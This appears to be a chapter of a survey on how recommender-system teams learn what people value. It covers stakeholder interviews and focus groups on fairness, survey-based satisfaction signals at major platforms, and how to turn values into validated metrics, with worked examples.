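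The researchers conducted 40 interviews of 30 to 45 minutes each: 10 with recruiters, 16 with other agency staff, 9 with job seekers and 5 with companies. To find job seekers, they sent a screening survey to the agency's panel and received 246 responses. In the survey, 74 people (30%) said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, half said they had not, and the rest didn't know. Those 74 most often suspected that the cause was their age, followed by their gender. The 30% figure is weak evidence about job seekers in general, because people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

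Each interviewee first explained what fairness in hiring meant to them. Recruiters and other staff mostly said that candidates must have the qualifications in the advertisement, and that age, gender or origin should then make no difference. Two sales managers added that small companies should reach the same qualified candidates as large ones. Only one person, a recruiter, spoke of fairness to both candidates and companies.

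Job seekers also stressed qualifications, and three of them wanted feedback from companies, including a respectful rejection that gave the reason. Company representatives spoke of an equal chance of an interview, though one described fairness as "what is best for the team". Some agency staff wanted to count personality or cultural fit as a qualification, which could allow the preferences that others hoped to exclude.

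The researchers then read out their own definition, which concerned recruiters or their software performing differently for different groups. They also presented hypothetical scenarios. In one, a search for a well-paid IT manager lists only men at the top, and the recruiter must scroll to the bottom to find qualified women or non-binary candidates. In another, a large organisation receives a more relevant list of candidates than an unknown start-up with a similar vacancy. Job seekers received two versions of the first scenario, at least one about a characteristic they had mentioned in the survey.

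Several interviewees found the all-male list unacceptable. Others explained it away by suggesting that the men were better qualified or that IT is a male-dominated field. None of the recruiters considered whether they would notice such a skew themselves. On the start-up, a sales manager thought recruiters might unconsciously work harder for a famous brand. When the conversation turned to personal experience, staff recalled customers who didn't want women with small children or applicants close to retirement.

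Finally, everyone considered how to judge whether a list of 20 recommended candidates was fair. Kaya and Bogers matched the answers to existing metrics.

| What interviewees wanted to check | Matching metric | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the shortlist reflects the qualified pool | Conditional demographic disparity | Differences between groups in the chance of selection, among qualified people |
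| Whether some candidates come too far down | Skew | A group's share of the ranked list against its desired share, given the pool |
| Whether the list is mixed | Category-based diversity | Variety in characteristics such as gender |
| How many job seekers the system reaches | Coverage | Percentage of available job seekers it recommends |
| Whether company size matters | Deviation from consumer fairness parity | Differences in the average number of candidates contacted for each group of companies |

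A team might need more than one of these measures. Suppose 25 people are qualified for a job, 5 of them women, and the system recommends ten. If two of the ten are women, the system has selected 40% of the women (2 of 5) and 40% of the men (8 of 20), which satisfies conditional parity. A strict half-and-half quota would select all the women and a quarter of the men, and only one interviewee fully supported equal quotas. But if the list with two women ranks them ninth and tenth, a recruiter who stops after five names will see only men. A measure of skew at the top of the list would catch this.

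Some difficult questions from the interviews also apply to the metrics. Somebody has to decide who is qualified, and Kaya and Bogers warn that past discrimination may already have affected people's experience and education. The table also has no row for the job seekers' wish for feedback, since a measure of who appears on a list can't capture how a company rejects somebody. The agency could measure feedback by counting the rejected applicants who receive a reason.

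It is also unclear whose ideas the metrics represent. Participants first talked about treating individuals equally, but by the end they were comparing groups. They may have changed their minds on reflection, or they may have been influenced by the definition and scenarios about group differences that they heard in between. Varying the order, or including a scenario without a skewed group, would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Kaya and Bogers had not yet applied the metrics to the system's actual recommendations, but planned to use them in audits.

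### Creators and dating app users design their own metrics

In *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to design metrics themselves. They held four 90-minute online focus groups with 13 providers: six content creators on platforms such as Instagram and YouTube, and seven dating app users. Dating app users also receive recommendations, but the researchers asked them to concentrate on how the apps showed their profiles to others.

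The researchers deliberately gave participants no definition of fairness. Participants described unfair experiences, used them to set goals and define fairness, and then each proposed at least one metric. For each metric, they had to specify the data it would need, the groups to compare and the point at which the platform would count as fair.

Creators mostly complained of too little exposure. One suggested comparing the average exposure of creators from different demographic groups, and calling the platform fair if the averages were within 5% of each other. Another wanted to measure what percentage of a feed came from accounts with few followers.

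On the dating apps, the problem was more often exposure to the wrong people. Some users who had excluded men kept receiving likes from them, and one participant had received a racist message from someone outside his stated preferences. He proposed that an app show each profile to at least 50–60% of the people the user wanted to reach. Another participant suggested counting the incompatible profiles each user sees. If a measure rewarded exposure alone, these unwanted encounters would count as successes.

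Participants also saw weaknesses in their own designs. One called the thresholds arbitrary and feared that developers would stop caring about people's experiences once a number looked good. Another pointed out that an app could meet its fairness target by becoming so hostile to a small group that everyone in it left, because the app would then have no one in that group to treat unfairly. Hearing that objection before choosing a target would help engineers.

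The groups also revealed conflicts. An illustrator thought that Instagram should ban AI-generated art because it took work from artists, while another participant made such art and would have found a ban unfair. Dating app users wanted to meet a wider variety of people, but worried that this would expose transgender users to abuse.

Most of the 13 participants were white women, and many were unsure how the algorithms worked. Their ideas for metrics were not specific enough for a platform to use directly. For the 5% rule, for example, an engineer would still have to choose whether to count exposure among a creator's followers or among all users. Smith and colleagues also caution that individual preferences may conflict with wider fairness, as when a dating app follows preferences that reflect racial prejudice.

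### Interviews, focus groups and workshops

Kaya and Bogers considered focus groups but couldn't gather enough people at the same time and place. They also thought people would speak more freely about discrimination in private. Individual interviews suit such subjects, and they prevent a confident manager from talking over a trainee. But participants never hear each other, so the researchers have to reconcile the answers afterwards without knowing whether a recruiter would have accepted a job seeker's reasons.

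Smith and colleagues chose focus groups to find disagreements and let people build on each other's ideas. By talking to each other, the illustrator and the AI artist discovered that Instagram couldn't satisfy both of them, though each could have stated a reasonable view in a separate interview. Group discussion is closer than separate interviews to the argument among affected people that discourse ethics requires, although 90 minutes leaves little time to resolve anything. Keeping each group to three or four people helped everyone take part.

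In a workshop, people also make something. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) describes seven workshops on social media and mental well-being, each with two to four people and lasting about two hours. Participants explored their experiences and then made prototypes. Because the subject was sensitive, the researchers took notes in paraphrase and photographed the results. Making a prototype forces people to be specific, because someone who asks for "more control" has to decide what the control does. It can also steer them towards buttons and menus. In the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, participants already had the most influence over the interface.

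A team can combine the formats. It could interview job seekers privately about discrimination, take anonymous versions of their accounts to a mixed focus group, and then hold a workshop on the measures.

### Signs of a weak consultation

The table of participants often shows which groups are missing. In the Danish study, seven of the nine job seekers were men, and most of the companies the researchers approached had no time or interest. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that their own project had left out the people it was meant to benefit because it had begun with those who were easy to contact.

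Letting staff speak for outsiders causes a problem that is harder to spot. Agency employees gave 26 of the 40 Danish interviews, and they know the work well, but it was the job seekers who asked for a reasoned rejection. Staff may still be the right people to ask about some matters. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held workshops with nine employees of the microlender Kiva because employees would decide what to do next and understood the trade-offs. Such a study can show how an organisation weighs its borrowers' interests, but the borrowers may see them differently. Some teams now use language models to simulate participants, but a simulated job seeker can't refuse to approve a design. Ekstrand and colleagues object that simulating participants conflicts with the purpose of representing people.

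Leading questions are easier to detect if researchers record what people say before showing them any material, as Kaya and Bogers did. Smith and colleagues withheld a definition of fairness throughout, which avoids suggesting an answer but makes the results harder to compare. Many participants spoke about transparency, which the researchers did not consider strictly a matter of fairness.

Even a well-run session has limited value if it is the only one, because participants can't check what the designers made of their answers. Of the 68 projects in Delgado and colleagues' review that elicited preferences or values through methods such as interviews and role-play, 57 engaged people just once. Burke and colleagues want the people concerned to validate every metric by judging whether it represents their goals and distinguishes good results from bad ones. At a second meeting, for example, a Danish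 job seeker could look at two shortlists with the same parity score and say whether they seemed equally fair.

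## Learning what users value from surveys, sliders and clicks

Twelve interviews with listeners may show that people want to discover new artists, but not which new artist a particular listener would be glad to hear. A ranking algorithm needs an estimate of how much each person would value each item. Large platforms therefore rely on signals they can collect from millions of people, and these signals often give conflicting evidence about what people want.

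### Four kinds of signal

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven major platforms. They discuss signals other than behaviour, including survey answers about individual items, quality scores that often come from paid raters, and controls that users set themselves.

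| Signal | Volume | Main cost | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as clicks and watch time | Almost every view | Very little, because normal use produces it | Heavy users and impulsive reactions count for more |
| Survey answers | Fewer than one view in 10,000 on one video platform | Interrupts people | Wording, the wish to look good, and who chooses to answer |
| Paid raters' labels | As many items as the company pays for | Wages and training | The guidelines' idea of quality, with one score for all viewers |
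| Controls, such as "show less" | Usually a few per cent of users | Effort for the user | Determined users count for more, including those who want to bury a post |

Defaults strongly affect how many people use a control. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure reliably measures what people want. Stray and colleagues add that a placebo control, which changes nothing, can make users more satisfied, and that users may not notice the effects of a real control even when they are large.

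But the few people who use controls can supply useful data. Facebook used actions such as clicking the X on a post to predict what users would dislike. When it added these predictions to its ranking, its "worth your time" survey measure rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

Paid raters can judge things that viewers' satisfaction doesn't reveal. In a 2021 account of its recommender, YouTube gives the example of people who are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. Its evaluators follow published guidelines to assess whether a video is misleading or harmful, and a model then extends their judgements to all videos. This lets a platform act on a value such as accuracy even when its users don't ask for it, though the company decides what counts as good under the guidelines.

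Survey results depend heavily on wording. Participants in the workshop had often found significant differences between asking "Does this post make you angry?" and asking whether it would make other people angry. People sometimes adjust their answers to look good, which researchers call social desirability bias, and asking about others is an old way to get around this. Asking whether something is "worth your time" is a problem because it is easy to say yes, so most answers fall at the top of the scale. YouTube once tried to spread the answers out by offering mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding".

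A company can also choose a survey question because of the results it gives. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

### Predicting everyone's answers from a few

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. A small box under the video reads "Are you satisfied with this video?", and viewers can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The box appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Kuaishou shows it on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it respond, so the company gets less than one answer per 10,000 views.

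To use such sparse data, a platform trains a model to estimate how everyone else would have answered. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one such model. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5, and converts each answer into a yes or a no, which a small model learns to predict. Its inputs include the main ranking model's predictions, such as the chance of a like, along with data on the user and the video. Much of the small model's information therefore comes from behaviour, which it learns to interpret by training on the survey answers.

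The next step is to correct for who answers surveys. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) found that people on a large Google system answered about 2% of surveys, and were more likely to answer when they were satisfied. They train a second model to predict each person's chance of responding, then weight each answer by 1 divided by that chance.

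Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 regular viewers and 1,000 occasional viewers. Among the regular viewers, 80% are satisfied and 4% respond, which gives 40 answers, 32 of them satisfied. Among the occasional viewers, 40% are satisfied and 1% respond, which gives 10 answers, 4 of them satisfied. In total, 72% of the answers are positive. If the platform weights each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate (25 for regular viewers and 100 for occasional viewers), the satisfied answers count for 32 × 25 + 4 × 100 = 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%, which is the true share of satisfied viewers.

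The correction works only as far as the platform can predict who responds. If satisfied occasional viewers were more likely to answer than dissatisfied ones, for reasons the data didn't show, the estimate would still be too high. Christakopoulou and colleagues also limit the weights so that a few people who rarely respond can't dominate the training, though this leaves some bias. In a live test, their method reduced unsatisfying experiences, especially among people who rarely answer surveys.

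Platforms then check the predictions against answers held out of training, and the results are modest. One company at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Meta reports that when its model predicts a match with someone's interests, the person agrees 63.2% of the time, up from 48.3% under an earlier rule of thumb. Even a weak prediction can improve a ranking over millions of views, but it may be badly wrong about any one person.

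Finally, the predicted answers have to affect the order in which items appear. The most direct way is to weight each predicted answer and add it to the scores for likes, follows and other behaviour. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok does this. The predicted answers include "I don't like it" and complaints that a video is, for example, sexually suggestive or hateful. After TikTok launched the model, dislikes fell by 2.57% and reports by 1.75%.

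Kuaishou instead changes the main model during training. Behaviour data would outweigh the few survey answers, so Li and colleagues give the answers a small, separate set of parameters. The main model can use these parameters, but its training on behaviour can't change them. Another training step teaches the main model to rank videos that people called satisfying above those they didn't. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time by 0.6% and 0.5%. In Meta's test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and engagement by 5.2%.

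Satisfaction and engagement rose together, which is encouraging, but companies have little reason to publish tests in which they didn't. Companies also have reason to favour survey questions that are good for business. *Retentive Relevance*, for example, presents a survey measure that is better than engagement or other survey questions at predicting whether people return the next day. A measure selected on that basis shows what brings people back, which may not be what they value.

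### YouTube's stars and Facebook's "worth your time"

YouTube first relied on clicks to decide what to recommend, but found that people were clicking on misleading titles and thumbnails. It added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. People can also regret spending a long time on a video, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction".

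A simplified version shows what difference this can make.

| | Video X | Video Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes watched | 9 | 5 |
| Share of viewers who call it worthwhile | 30% | 80% |
| Minutes × worthwhile share | 2.7 | 4.0 |

X ranks first by minutes, but Y ranks first when minutes are multiplied by the worthwhile share. X would need a worthwhile share of more than 44% to rank first again.

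The multiplication assumes that people who found a video worthwhile watched it for as long as everyone else. Suppose instead that the 30% who found X worthwhile stayed for 20 minutes, and the rest left after about four. The average is still 9 minutes, but X now provides 6 worthwhile minutes per viewer, more than Y could provide even if everyone found it worthwhile. A platform therefore needs to link each answer to that person's watch time. Even then, counting minutes favours longer videos. A two-minute repair guide that 95% of viewers found worthwhile would score 1.9, below both X and Y.

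YouTube still uses surveys. Its *Recommendations* page, online in September 2026, lists satisfaction surveys among the sources of feedback, and a YouTube help page gives "long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of the algorithm's two goals. Neither page gives the weight of a survey answer relative to a click.

Facebook's practice is harder to establish. In an undated explanation that was still online in March 2026, Meta confirms that Facebook asks users whether posts were "worth your time" and predicts their answers. Meta sorts the most-used of more than 100 prediction models into three groups and puts this one in the middle group, below predictions of clicks, shares and viewing time. But in *Facebook Feed AI system*, a description updated in June 2026, Meta doesn't list it among the significant predictions, and nearly all of those listed are about behaviour.

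This doesn't prove that Facebook has dropped the question, because Meta says it lists only some of the significant predictions. *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, also lists no survey prediction, although Meta had announced in January that its survey model was feeding into the final ranking formula for Reels. Meta may have removed the model or considered it too minor to list. In January it had described the effect on videos of high predicted interest as a "modest boost".

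### Can behaviour or stated preferences be trusted?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that learning from behaviour can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a party host. A guest may empty a bowl of potato chips while hoping that nobody refills it, so a host who refills it because it is empty makes the guest worse off. The host would probably be right to refill an empty salad bowl.

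Their mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". System 2 benefits from each item until it has had enough. But after any item, there is a probability p that system 1 carries the person straight on to the next one, before system 2 can decide to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. Once system 2 has had enough, the person stays for p/(1 − p) further items on average, and each one wastes time that they could have spent on something else. So:

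net benefit = (items system 2 wants × net gain per item) − (p/(1 − p) × value of the time per item)

Suppose system 2 wants ten items on average, time is worth 1 unit per item, and each wanted item brings a net gain of 0.5. If p is zero, the average session lasts ten items and brings a net benefit of 5. If the platform switches to moreish content that raises p to 0.8, the person overstays by four items on average. The session grows to 14 items, but the benefit falls to 1. Better content that kept system 2 interested for 14 items would produce a session of the same length with a benefit of 7.

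The platform can't use session length alone to distinguish these two changes. If it keeps increasing moreishness, sessions reach 15 items, where the benefit is zero. If sessions get any longer, the person stops visiting, which would explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that all moreish content is bad, since a video can appeal to both systems.

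Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that their model assumes system 2's preferences are the "actual" ones. A sceptic could argue the reverse. Telling a platform that you would like more documentaries takes little effort, whereas watching football uses up an evening. Someone who asks for documentaries but always watches football may simply like football and wish they were a different sort of person. A recommender that followed the stated preference would then serve an aspiration that its user doesn't act on.

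This worry applies more to some questions than to others. Kuaishou asks people what they think of the video they are watching, which leaves limited room for aspiration. Researchers have also tried sliders for Schwartz's values on social media feeds. These cover general priorities, so they leave much more room for it. Even when behaviour and stated wishes agree, they can be a bad guide. Stray and colleagues ask whether a recommender should refuse to show dieting videos to someone who has asked for them but appears to have an eating disorder.

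### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured how far an engagement ranking differs from what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and, for each one, judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. For political tweets, they also answered questions about the two political sides.

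The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings vary; by a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) The selected tweets also made readers feel worse about those opponents.

Participants preferred the algorithm's tweets overall by only 0.06 standard deviations, and they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets to the algorithm's by 0.18. Their behaviour would have suggested a much stronger preference for the algorithm, because people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day in a long-running Twitter experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

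Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those the algorithm chose, and fewer of them were hostile to either political side.

However, the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers found no significant difference between this feed and the algorithm's in how readers felt about either side. Participants' answers look more like a real preference for agreeable politics than a recital of civic ideals, since people reciting ideals might have been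 expected to ask for more opposing views. A platform could satisfy that preference only by making its feeds somewhat less diverse.

The simulation has important limits. It drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The simulated feed used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to rely on predictions for most posts, and companies report weak correlations for such predictions.

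Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the increase in tweets from the reader's own side. The researchers chose that extra criterion, rather than the participants.

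## Turning a value into something measurable

A platform can ask viewers whether a video was worth watching, but surveying listeners won't show whether a music service gives new artists a fair chance. To act on a value like this kind of fairness, a team has to define it precisely enough to compute a number, a step social scientists call operationalisation. Mistakes here are easy to miss, because a number can look precise and still measure something other than the value.

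### From a value to a requirement

Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes a three-level tool for this work called the values hierarchy. Values such as privacy are at the top. Norms, in the middle, state what respecting a value means in a particular setting. Design requirements, at the bottom, are specific enough for engineers to implement.

Designers have to decide what they mean by a value before moving down the levels. Van de Poel gives three conceptions of privacy from law and moral philosophy, and shows that each would lead to a different health app. The last column of the table adds an invented measure for a recommender.

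| Privacy means | Requirements for a health app | Possible measure for a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: others don't know the information | Collect as little as possible, store it anonymously, delete it after some time | Number of personal details stored per user |
| Control: people decide what they share, with whom and why | Record each user's decisions and let them change their minds | Share of data uses that the user has agreed to |
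| Contextual integrity: information goes only where people find it fitting, such as to a doctor but not an employer | Establish the norms for sharing in advance and build them into the data flows | Number of transfers that break those norms |

Suppose a user of a music app understands the settings and agrees to share everything. The app then scores perfectly if privacy means control over personal data, but badly if it means secrecy. Readers can't interpret a team's "privacy score" unless the team says which definition it used.

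IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farming technology, stresses that designers cannot deduce norms from values, or requirements from norms. In its example, the value is autonomy, one norm is to refrain from steering users' decisions, and one requirement is to always show the different options. Another team could accept the same norm and write different requirements, so each step needs its own justification.

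Designers can also work upwards from an existing requirement by asking why they are pursuing it. Only the people who decided that X should boost posts from small accounts could say why they did so, since the code doesn't reveal their purpose.

Van de Poel's hierarchy stops at requirements, but a ranking algorithm needs a number, so recommender teams also have to turn requirements into measures. Burke and colleagues do this for their hypothetical music service, and their table shows how goals can be lost in the process. The sample measures for listeners are ratings, reviews, music knowledge and sharing. Ratings could capture enjoyment and music knowledge could capture one kind of personal development, but none of the four is an obvious measure of well-being, which is also one of the listeners' goals.

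Some values may not need a number. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) breaks 11 values for machine learning into criteria and describes three kinds of evidence that a system meets them. Quantifiable indicators are numbers, such as error rates. Process-oriented practices are things the developers do, such as obscuring personal data. Signifiers are documents that explain the system, such as a statement of how long the company keeps people's data.

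For privacy, Yurrita and colleagues list six criteria, including consent and the right to erase data, and seven pieces of evidence. Five are documents and two are practices, with no numerical measures. The evidence for fairness and performance is mainly numerical, but the framework doesn't set thresholds because an acceptable error rate depends on the application.

Yurrita and colleagues arrange their values in a circle, modelled on Schwartz's, so that conflicts such as the one between explainability and privacy are visible from the start. In their example, a team builds a model to accept or refuse life insurance applications. The team wants to explain each decision and also protect applicants' medical data, but some methods of explanation compare an applicant with people in the training data, which could expose those people's records.

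When a procedure would serve a value better than a number, a recommender team can use the procedure instead of inventing a poor number. But an algorithm can't maximise a written procedure, so values expressed only this way will limit what the system may do without affecting which of two permitted items comes first.

### Tests for a measure

Once a team has a number, it needs to check whether that number measures the value. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) draws on political science, education and psychology for ways to do this. It starts by distinguishing a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from the measure that stands in for it. A teacher's effectiveness, for example, is a construct. Computer scientists often treat the two as the same, and then have no way to notice when they differ.

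Stray and colleagues apply most of these tests to recommenders and add two requirements, fairness across groups and acceptance by the people affected. To illustrate the tests, suppose a news app wants its readers to be well informed about public affairs, and measures this by the minutes they spend on articles about politics and the economy.

| Test | Question | For reading minutes |
|---|---|---|
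| Reliability | Are the results similar when nothing relevant has changed? | A reader's total should be similar in two ordinary weeks |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Someone who reads long reports every day should score above someone who only checks football results |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole idea, and nothing else? | Minutes leave out whether the reader understood anything |
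| Convergent validity | Does it agree with accepted measures of the same idea? | People with more minutes should do better in a news quiz |
| Discriminant validity | Does it mostly capture something else? | Minutes may reflect how much free time people have |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to compute it? | People with more minutes might be likelier to vote |
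| Fairness across groups | Does a score mean the same for everyone? | Slow readers get more minutes from the same article |
| Acceptance | Do the people affected accept the measure and how the team chose it? | Readers may object to the app timing them |

Reliability is often the easiest property to check. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model, using his pupils' test results, rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so something was wrong with the measure.

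Face validity is a weak test. An implausible measure is probably wrong, but many bad measures look plausible. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares face validity to a statistical test that can reject a hypothesis but never confirm it.

To find the patients who most needed extra care, for example, American health programmes used a model that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sicker people generally cost more, but Black patients had cost less than white patients with the same needs, partly because they had less access to care. Jacobs and Wallach report that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Tests of discriminant and predictive validity would both have revealed the problem.

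A music service would make the same mistake if it used past plays to measure demand for musicians whom it had rarely recommended.

Evidence of convergent validity can mislead, because two measures can correlate by sharing a flaw. If a team checks reading minutes against clicks on the same articles, the two will probably correlate, but both leave out understanding, so the news quiz would be a better comparison. A perfect correlation would also be a bad sign, because a new measure that exactly reproduces an old one adds no information.

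On fairness, Stray and colleagues point out that if older people read more slowly, time spent on an item will overstate how satisfied they are. A platform that optimised for reading time would then be less likely to notice when its recommendations served older people badly.

The people affected by two measures may trust only one of them, even if both predict an outcome equally well. To build trust, Stray and colleagues suggest publishing how the company calculates a measure, having outsiders audit it, or letting a panel of users choose it.

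Jacobs and Wallach emphasise that validity is a matter of degree, and in practice researchers rarely run every test. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which proposes a measure of how far search rankings reinforce gender stereotypes, goes through the list of tests. The paper leaves out face validity as subjective and states that predictive validity can't be properly assessed without a user study. Many measures of recommender values have the same limitation, because a team can compute them from stored data but would have to study people to validate them.

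### Goodhart's law

A measure can also pass all these tests and then fail because a company starts to use it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Stray and colleagues give the example of school tests, which mean less once pupils' progress depends on them, because teachers start teaching to the test.

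YouTube's early reliance on clicks shows how this works in a recommender. Suppose 100 people see a video with an honest title, and five click, four of whom are glad they did. With a misleading title, 12 click but only three are glad. As long as nothing depends on clicks, most uploaders have little reason to mislead, and clicks are a reasonable sign of interest. Once clicks decide what the system recommends, it favours the misleading title, and other uploaders copy it. The team validated the measure using clicks from a time when most titles were honest, which is no longer the case, partly because of the new ranking.

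Some of the damage happens even if nobody games the system. On one platform, the correlation between predicted and actual survey answers was only about 0.2. If the relationship is roughly linear, an item whose prediction is two standard deviations above average will, on average, be only 0.4 standard deviations above average in people's actual answers. By picking the items with the highest predictions, the algorithm also picks those the model overestimated most.

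Stray and colleagues advise teams to write down what a measure leaves out and to keep monitoring those gaps and talking to users, partly because people's values change. Teams therefore have to repeat validity tests after the system starts optimising for a measure. Even when the tests find a problem, the usual response is a narrow fix, such as X's labels for posts that solicit replies.

### Eight metrics for a medieval archive

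Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald tried to turn people's values into measures in *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*. They worked with Monasterium.net, an online archive of more than 685,000 documents and the largest host of medieval charters, which are legal records such as grants of land. Historians use the archive over months or years, so a click shows very little about whether a recommendation was useful.

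The researchers chose 25 experts from more than 70 candidates, aiming for a mix of roles and a balance of men and women. They formed five groups of five:

- **Upstream:** archivists, curators and librarians
- **Providers:** people from bodies that digitise or collect the documents
- **System:** developers and directors of platforms
- **Consumers:** researchers, educators and students
- **Downstream:** publishers, editors and technologists

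The 60-minute sessions, held in March 2025, covered how visible each collection should be, how the system should adapt to users' expertise, and transparency and trust. To draw out disagreement, the researchers used provocative statements, such as the claim that nobody needs to know why a recommendation appears as long as it is relevant.

Everyone wanted relevant recommendations that took account of the context of their research. There was also strong opposition to recommending whatever is popular. One participant from the downstream group asked, "Why do I care if the charter is trending or not?" Another argued that a document may be interesting because nobody has looked at it for 150 years. But someone in the system group thought that popular items might help newcomers who don't know what the archive contains.

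Participants disagreed more about whether the system should represent all collections equally or highlight the best documents. One archivist had never thought of Monasterium.net as a competition between archives. Another upstream participant said that the most beautiful finds are unexpected and that equal representation makes them more likely. A provider warned that the current material "perpetuates the interests of the scientists of the 19th and early 20th century", because those scientists' priorities influenced what is available and well described today.

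In another dispute, one researcher wanted only charters with specific features, while another thought scholars need constant challenges to avoid following the wrong track. Archivists debated whether a simpler interface would sacrifice scholarly value. A researcher was happy to give feedback to a system that visibly learned from it, but the system group preferred settings that users adjust themselves.

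The researchers noticed in the transcripts that people kept referring to stages of their work. They organised the material into four stages and proposed two "metric directions" for each. The last column of the table gives one thing an engineer would still need in order to compute each measure.

| Stage | Metric direction | What it would measure | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Research path quality | Whether successive recommendations form a coherent path with room for surprises | A definition of coherence |
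| Discovery | Collection representation | How recommendations are distributed across archives, periods and types of document | The right shares |
| Interaction | Contextual appropriateness | Whether recommendations adapt as a user's questions and expertise develop | A way to detect the development |
| Interaction | Control effectiveness | Whether filtering and rejecting items improves later recommendations | A test of improvement |
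| Integration | Metadata-weighted relevance | Relevance, adjusted for how fully each document is described | The size of the adjustment |
| Integration | Document relationship insight | Whether recommendations help people see connections between documents | A test of whether they helped |
| Impact | Research integration | How often recommended documents end up in publications, teaching or curated collections | Years of data on what researchers produce |
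| Impact | Cross-stakeholder value alignment | How well the system balances the groups' priorities | A weight for each priority |

None of the eight metrics has a formula, but some are closer to one than others. Metadata-weighted relevance would adapt precision and recall, the standard measures of the share of recommended items that are relevant and the share of relevant items that are recommended. Collection representation requires little more than counting. Cross-stakeholder value alignment is much further away, because choosing its weights would mean settling the disputes between the groups.

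The researchers acknowledge that they still have to implement the measures and check whether these match how satisfied the people concerned are. Of the tests above, they have made a good start on content validity, because experts named the concerns that the measures should cover. But five people sharing an hour have only about 12 minutes each, and the sample included few non-experts. A schoolteacher looking for one interesting charter, for example, might have defended popularity more strongly.

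### Three archives and one number

It is possible to give collection representation a formula, and doing so shows how many decisions remain. Suppose three archives supply all the documents on a site. Archive A holds 50% of them but gets 80% of the recommendations, B holds 30% and gets 15%, and C holds 20% and gets 5%. A simple measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences:

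½ × (|0.80 − 0.50| + |0.15 − 0.30| + |0.05 − 0.20|) = ½ × 0.60 = 0.30

A score of 0 means that the shares match exactly. To reach 0 here, 30% of the recommendations would have to move from A to the other two archives.

This assumes that each archive's share of recommendations should be proportional to its holdings. But the upstream participant wanted "equal representation", which could also mean the same share for every archive. To correct for past neglect, a site might even favour small archives by making the shares inversely proportional to holdings.

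| Target | A | B | C | Distance from the actual recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to holdings | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.30 |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.47 |
| Inverse to holdings | 19% | 32% | 48% | 0.61 |

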